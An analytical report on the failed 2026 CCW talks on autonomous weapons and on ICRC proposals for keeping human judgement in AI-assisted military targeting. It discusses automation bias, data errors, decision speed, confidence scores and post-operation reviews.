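In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called on states to negotiate a binding instrument with clear prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons, and to conclude the talks by 2026. They argued that without a specific agreement, states could hold different views on how the general rules apply. They renewed the appeal on 25 August 2026, warning that the world was "dangerously close" to machines autonomously targeting humans, according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026). The 2023 appeal asked for a ban on some autonomous weapons and limits on others, so the newspaper overstated it by describing it as a call to ban them.

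By then the deadline for finishing a treaty had in effect become a deadline for starting negotiations. In a June paper, the ICRC (2026) asked states to start negotiating a new protocol at that year's CCW Review Conference. The CCW is a framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, and each protocol binds the states that accept it.

The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed launching negotiations. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Under the CCW's consensus rule, any one of its 128 parties can block a proposal.

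Løvold (2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main terms were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Supporters then gave up the word "protocol" in stages, and at about two o'clock on Saturday morning they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", although the convention's full title refers to "Prohibitions or Restrictions". Both terms had been removed by half past three.

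States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, gave the same wording and period in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). ABC News confirmed the verb "elaborate" and that states had not committed to binding rules. The changes matter because a protocol would have been binding, whereas an "instrument" could be a treaty, a political declaration or a mixture. Rauf thinks the ambiguity is deliberate.

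Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia for weakening the text, as do activists quoted by ABC News, but in his account of the last hours, the final objections came from Russia. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might see the glass as half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. It had asked for that mandate, so the conference was a defeat for its proposal, though the subject stays on the CCW's agenda.

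On 24 November, Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, made the broader demand to the UN Security Council that no weapon, technology or method of war should put the fighting beyond human control. This wording is broad enough to cover decision support. The Geneva talks concern autonomous weapons, so even a binding result in 2028 would probably leave strike lists that a human approves to existing law and national policy.

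Supporters of a treaty may also pursue one outside the CCW. Rauf expects them to consider an "Oslo Process" if the next two years bring little progress. The name refers to the talks that led to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which willing states negotiated among themselves after CCW talks had failed to produce one. No single government could veto such a treaty, but it would bind only the states that joined. Neither Russia nor the United States has joined the ban on cluster munitions.

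## How human judgement can erode, and what the ICRC proposes

If the Geneva talks produce rules only for autonomous weapons, the safety of civilians near a target on a strike list will depend largely on the officer who approves the strike. The 2024 documents explain how an AI decision-support system's output can replace that officer's own legal assessment, even though the officer still signs every order.

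### Automation bias

The ICRC considers automation bias most acute under stress and time pressure, and officers who approve strikes often work under both. Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested the effect in two simulations with several hundred students and online volunteers. Participants saw a rapid series of images, each marked friend or foe. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say whether it had been friend or foe. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

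The participants did not know that the robot's opinions were random. When the robot disagreed with them, they changed their answer about six times in ten in one experiment and two times in three in the other. About 70 per cent of their first answers were correct, but only about half of their final answers were.

The participants were not soldiers and had no other intelligence to check. Many were probably unsure after such a brief glimpse, and listening to a second opinion is sensible in that case. Nobody received the same advice from a human, so the results do not show that people trust machines more than colleagues. Even so, the participants had the final say and did little better than chance because they deferred to uninformative advice.

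In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) compared human and AI advice by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Over-reliance appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public whose knowledge of AI differed before the experiment began, so the study cannot show what effect a training course would have.

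### What a user needs to know about an output

An officer who resists automation bias still has to know what to question. Holland Michel set out the argument of his ICRC study in an article for the law and policy site Just Security, *The Machine Got it Wrong?* (2024). He argues that every output contains uncertainties, assumptions and biases:

- An uncertainty is something the user does not know. An infrared satellite image has no colour, for example, which matters if colour would show that a vehicle is civilian.
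- An assumption turns data into information. Air-defence software might mark any aircraft approaching at more than 300 knots as a threat, although airliners also fly that fast.
- A bias is a systematic mismatch between the world the developers had in mind and the place where an army uses the system. Software that treats anyone with a gun as a threat will endanger farmers who guard livestock.

Holland Michel does not believe developers can remove bias altogether, so he wants armies to use a system only where its biases are less likely to matter. He also objects to saying that "the machine got it wrong", because a computer follows its code and the people who act on a misidentification make the mistake.

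This view is consistent with the ICRC's position that only people can comply with the law or break it. But it leads to what Holland Michel calls an "accountability gap". An operator who could not have known about a hidden assumption is not fully to blame, and Holland Michel thinks designers and senior leaders are unlikely to face a court either. The state remains responsible under international law for what its forces do. That might bring a victim's family compensation, but it would not identify anyone who should have acted differently.

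### Wartime data and errors that spread

Probasco, Toner and colleagues warn in *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025) that wartime data are both scarce and skewed. Even an army's figures about its own side can be wrong. CEPA's *AI would have failed to protect Mosul* reports that in 2014 the Iraqi security forces counted "ghost soldiers", who gave up half their pay to stay at home. US Central Command expected the Iraqis to hold off a few thousand Islamic State fighters, who then took Mosul. A better algorithm using the same troop numbers would have produced the same error.

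The ICRC says a model may need to be re-evaluated or retrained when new tactics make its training data out of date. But retraining can also put civilians at risk. Suppose an army that keeps losing lorries to drones starts moving its troops in delivery vans. If the enemy then retrains its recognition software on the new pattern, the software becomes more likely to classify civilian delivery vans as military.

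In the Challenges Report's example of how errors can spread, one tool classifies possible targets in drone footage, a second recommends a weapon and a third forecasts the enemy's response. If each tool is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 86% of the time. In practice, the later tools start from the first one's label, so their outputs may seem to confirm that label when they only repeat its error. The AI safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf made a similar point on Democracy Now! in August 2026, adding that people tend to accept such recommendations without corroborating them.

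Predictions about individuals raise a legal problem as well as a technical one. Suppose a program gives a man a high score because he often changes his phone number, as known militants did in the past. Holland Michel notes that civilians in Gaza also change numbers, because they lose their phones or their service. Under IHL, civilians lose their protection only while they themselves take a direct part in hostilities, and an attacker in doubt must treat a person as a civilian. The past behaviour of other people might therefore justify a closer look at this man, but not an attack on him. Zhou and Greipl advise particular caution with predictions of the risk individuals pose, and say that the training data may make it legally questionable to rely on such predictions.

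### The dispute over speed

Armies want AI-DSS largely because they hope to decide faster than the enemy. Many officers describe combat with the OODA loop, a model by the US Air Force officer John Boyd in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. The side that completes the loop faster can act before its opponent has understood the situation. For example, an artillery battery may fire and drive away within minutes. If a headquarters needs half an hour to approve a strike on it, the strike will miss and the battery can fire again from somewhere else.

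In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), a major in the Italian Army, argues for a faster operational tempo. He examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that drafts courses of action, and expects such tools to speed up operations and reduce the mental workload of commanders and their staff. He also warns against relying on them too much.

Speed can save civilians too. In the bridge example, a staff that finishes planning by midnight can choose the night strike, which would kill far fewer people. A slower staff may have to strike during daytime traffic or let the column cross.

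In 2019, the ICRC said that AI systems may need to inform decisions at "human speed" rather than accelerate them to "machine speed". The Challenges Report adds that faster operations increase the risk of miscalculation and escalation. It recommends that armed forces preserve "tactical patience", the established practice of deliberately pausing to let a situation develop and more options emerge.

The two positions often concern different parts of the loop, so they conflict less than they seem to. If software collates reports in one minute instead of an hour, the commander could use the 59 minutes saved for the proportionality assessment, or headquarters could demand the next strike 59 minutes sooner. The ICRC objects to the second use. *From reliability to fit*, a US Army War College publication, points out that AI-enabled command systems also shift a larger share of the thinking to machines.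 Staff used to form their own picture of the battle by reading the reports, and they may need some of the saved time to form one again.

Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* (2020) questions whether AI will make wars faster. The paper separates prediction, which AI makes better and easier, from judgement about what matters. Once one side predicts well, a clever enemy will try to change the problem, and the war may drag on. This argument depends on how enemies adapt, so it can still apply even though AI has improved enormously since 2020. It gives armies a military reason to keep people who can notice that the problem has changed.

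### The claim that AI can spare civilians

The ICRC partly agrees that AI can reduce civilian harm. It thinks AI tools can probably help staff gather public online information about where civilians are, which matters most in cities, and choose the weapon that endangers the fewest people. It also wants armed forces to build tools specifically for protection, which could track civilian movements and alert troops to them, or recognise the red cross and other protective emblems. Zhou and Greipl suggest software that maps how power, water and other systems connect, so that planners can see what else would fail if they hit one part.

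Better maps could also change what the law requires in practice. Geairon (2026), in *Deciding under algorithms*, argues that AI-DSS leave the rules on attacks unchanged but alter what commanders can foresee. A commander whose software shows that a substation supplies a hospital can no longer treat the hospital's loss of power as unforeseeable. But users may mistake a gap in the data for an absence of harm. If nobody recorded that the substation supplies the hospital, the software will show few consequences from attacking it.

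The ICRC attaches two reservations to its agreement. The first is that armed forces seem to be collecting more data to identify targets, but it is unclear whether they are investing similarly in data about people and objects they may not attack. A system trained mainly on targets will be better at identifying them than at recognising who and what must not be attacked. The second is that AI cannot correct an unlawful targeting policy, and will probably spread its effects faster and more widely. For example, if an army's rules allow too many civilian deaths per strike, finding targets faster will lead to more civilian deaths.

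A guest post on the ICRC's blog, *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024), is more sceptical and warns that AI adds uncertainty about where data come from and how reliable they are. Neither the ICRC nor its critics offer field data on whether AI-DSS have reduced or increased civilian deaths overall. The ICRC's view that the effect depends on how armies design and use the tools is reasonable on this evidence.

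### The proposed safeguards and their weaknesses

One proposal in the 2024 documents is to use AI-DSS only in conditions for which developers have tested them. This would stop an army from using a system built for desert warfare in a city without further testing. The proposal works less well once the fighting changes the conditions, because someone has to notice the change and be willing to switch the system off mid-campaign.

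Besides keeping AI-DSS out of nuclear command and control, the ICRC wants to limit the tasks they perform elsewhere. It considers AI better suited to problems with a finite set of outcomes and good test data, such as planning transport or choosing between available weapons, than to inferring an enemy's intentions or the purpose behind a person's actions. These limits are hard to maintain when outputs are shared and used for other tasks. For example, a forecast of fuel deliveries made for logistics officers can later be used in a targeting file as evidence that a depot is military.

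Zhou and Greipl say that systems that keep learning during use may also need limits, because they are particularly unpredictable. But a system that stops learning becomes outdated as the enemy adapts. Armies could reduce this problem by retraining systems at intervals and testing each new version before release, though they would still be using the old version while testing the new one.

Confidence scores show the user a system's estimate of how likely its output is to be correct. The 2024 expert report illustrates their limits with a system that gives a 95 per cent score that someone is wearing a uniform. The score covers only the clothing, and the person might be a military medic, a chaplain, or a wounded or surrendering soldier, all of whom IHL protects from attack.

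The score can be misleading even about what people are wearing. Suppose developers test a program on 500 people in uniform and 500 in civilian dress, and it flags 475 of the first group and 25 of the second, so 95 per cent of the people it flags are in uniform. An army then uses it in a town where only 20 people in 1,000 wear uniforms. At the same error rates, the program will flag 19 people in uniform and 49 who are not. Only 28 per cent of those flagged will be in uniform, but the screen may still show 95 per cent. If four of the 19 are medics or wounded, an officer who treats everyone flagged as a lawful target will be right 15 times out of 68. Developers can correct the score for the local population, but only if they know what proportion of people there wear uniforms.

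Model cards are short documents in which developers describe a system's training data, intended uses and known limitations. They help the officials who buy and review a system, but an officer with only minutes to approve a strike is unlikely to read one. Developers also cannot list flaws they have not found, and a card becomes outdated when the fighting changes.

Training could teach users to recognise automation bias and the weaknesses of their system. But Horowitz and Kahn found over-reliance among people who knew a little about AI, so a half-day course might increase officers' confidence more than their understanding. Training also puts the burden on the operator. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* observes that legal discussion of verification has focused on operators' time, knowledge and biases. An operator cannot make up for a commander who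 sets a quota of targets or a developer who hides the underlying evidence.

Cross-checking addresses the problem more directly. The ICRC argues that combatants must assess information from all sources reasonably available to them, and that one system's output is unlikely to be enough, especially for an attack planned in advance. Cross-checking is only useful if the sources are independent, because two programs that rely on the same phone records may both be misled by the same errors.

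The other safeguards all take time, so they depend on deliberately slowing decisions down. Giving each name on a strike list ten minutes instead of 20 seconds would take 30 times as many officers to review the same number of names in the same time. An army could hire and train them or accept fewer strikes, but it will be reluctant to do either if it expects its enemy not to slow down. The ICRC does not specify a minimum time, and a single figure would make little sense for both a planned strike and defence against an incoming rocket.

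### From the 2024 documents to the 16 recommendations

In April 2025 the ICRC attached preliminary recommendations on AI-DSS to its submission to the UN Secretary-General. The ICRC counts 16 of them in a June 2026 FAQ. The list opens with the principle of preserving human control and judgement, then gives seven recommendations on design, development and review, and eight on use.

In its submission, the ICRC strengthened some of the earlier ideas. It says states "must" include an AI-DSS in the legal review of a weapon system it belongs to, as Zhou and Greipl had proposed. Users "must" assess other available information and may not base a legal assessment on an AI-DSS alone. The ICRC also added that an AI-DSS must not generate target profiles or recommendations that feed directly into weapons that attack people autonomously. This rules out one way a tool that only advises could become part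 of an anti-personnel autonomous weapon.

The ICRC also recommends that armies carry out reviews after operations, covering how reliable the system's output was, how users responded to it and what happened to civilians. If an army finds a problem, it should have a process for suspending the system until the army has modified, retested and reviewed it again. This is one of the most useful recommendations because it could produce the field evidence that the debate lacks. However, the ICRC does not ask armies to publish the results, so outsiders might never see them.

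Other ideas became weaker or disappeared. The list does not name confidence scores or model cards, but it includes interfaces that let users challenge an output and see how the system weighted its data, and a record of the limits of testing. It sets no separate limit on systems that keep learning, but it recommends new tests whenever a modification alters a system's function or effects. A system that changes constantly would therefore need constant testing, which in practice comes close to a ban. The wording on tactical patience is some of the softest, since armed forces "should consider" how to maintain it. None of the 16 recommendations singles out predictions about individuals, although such predictions can put a person on a strike list and Zhou and Greipl had urged particular caution about them.

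### What states have adopted

The ICRC made its submission in response to resolution 79/239, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against and five states abstaining. The resolution affirms that international law, including IHL, applies to military AI and recognises the need for a "human-centric" approach, close to the ICRC's own term. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect views on the opportunities and challenges of military AI. The resolution is not binding on states and sets no limits on particular systems. The Secretary-General reported on the views in 2025, and later that year the Assembly arranged for states to hold informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026.

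A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a non-binding call to action there. Israel attended but did not endorse it, and the organisers had not invited Russia. The Asser Institute's *Decision support systems and human-machine interaction* lists questions for a REAIM session, including how systems meant to support users' decisions can end up replacing them.

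At the Hague summit, the United States presented its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is also non-binding. The number of endorsing states grew from 32 to 54, according to *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*. Russia and China are not among them. The declaration calls for personnel who can make "appropriate context-informed judgments", but Holland Michel thinks this understates how hard it is to teach people to make such judgments quickly.

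Support for the REAIM texts then fell. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China declined. At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and the United States and China did not sign.
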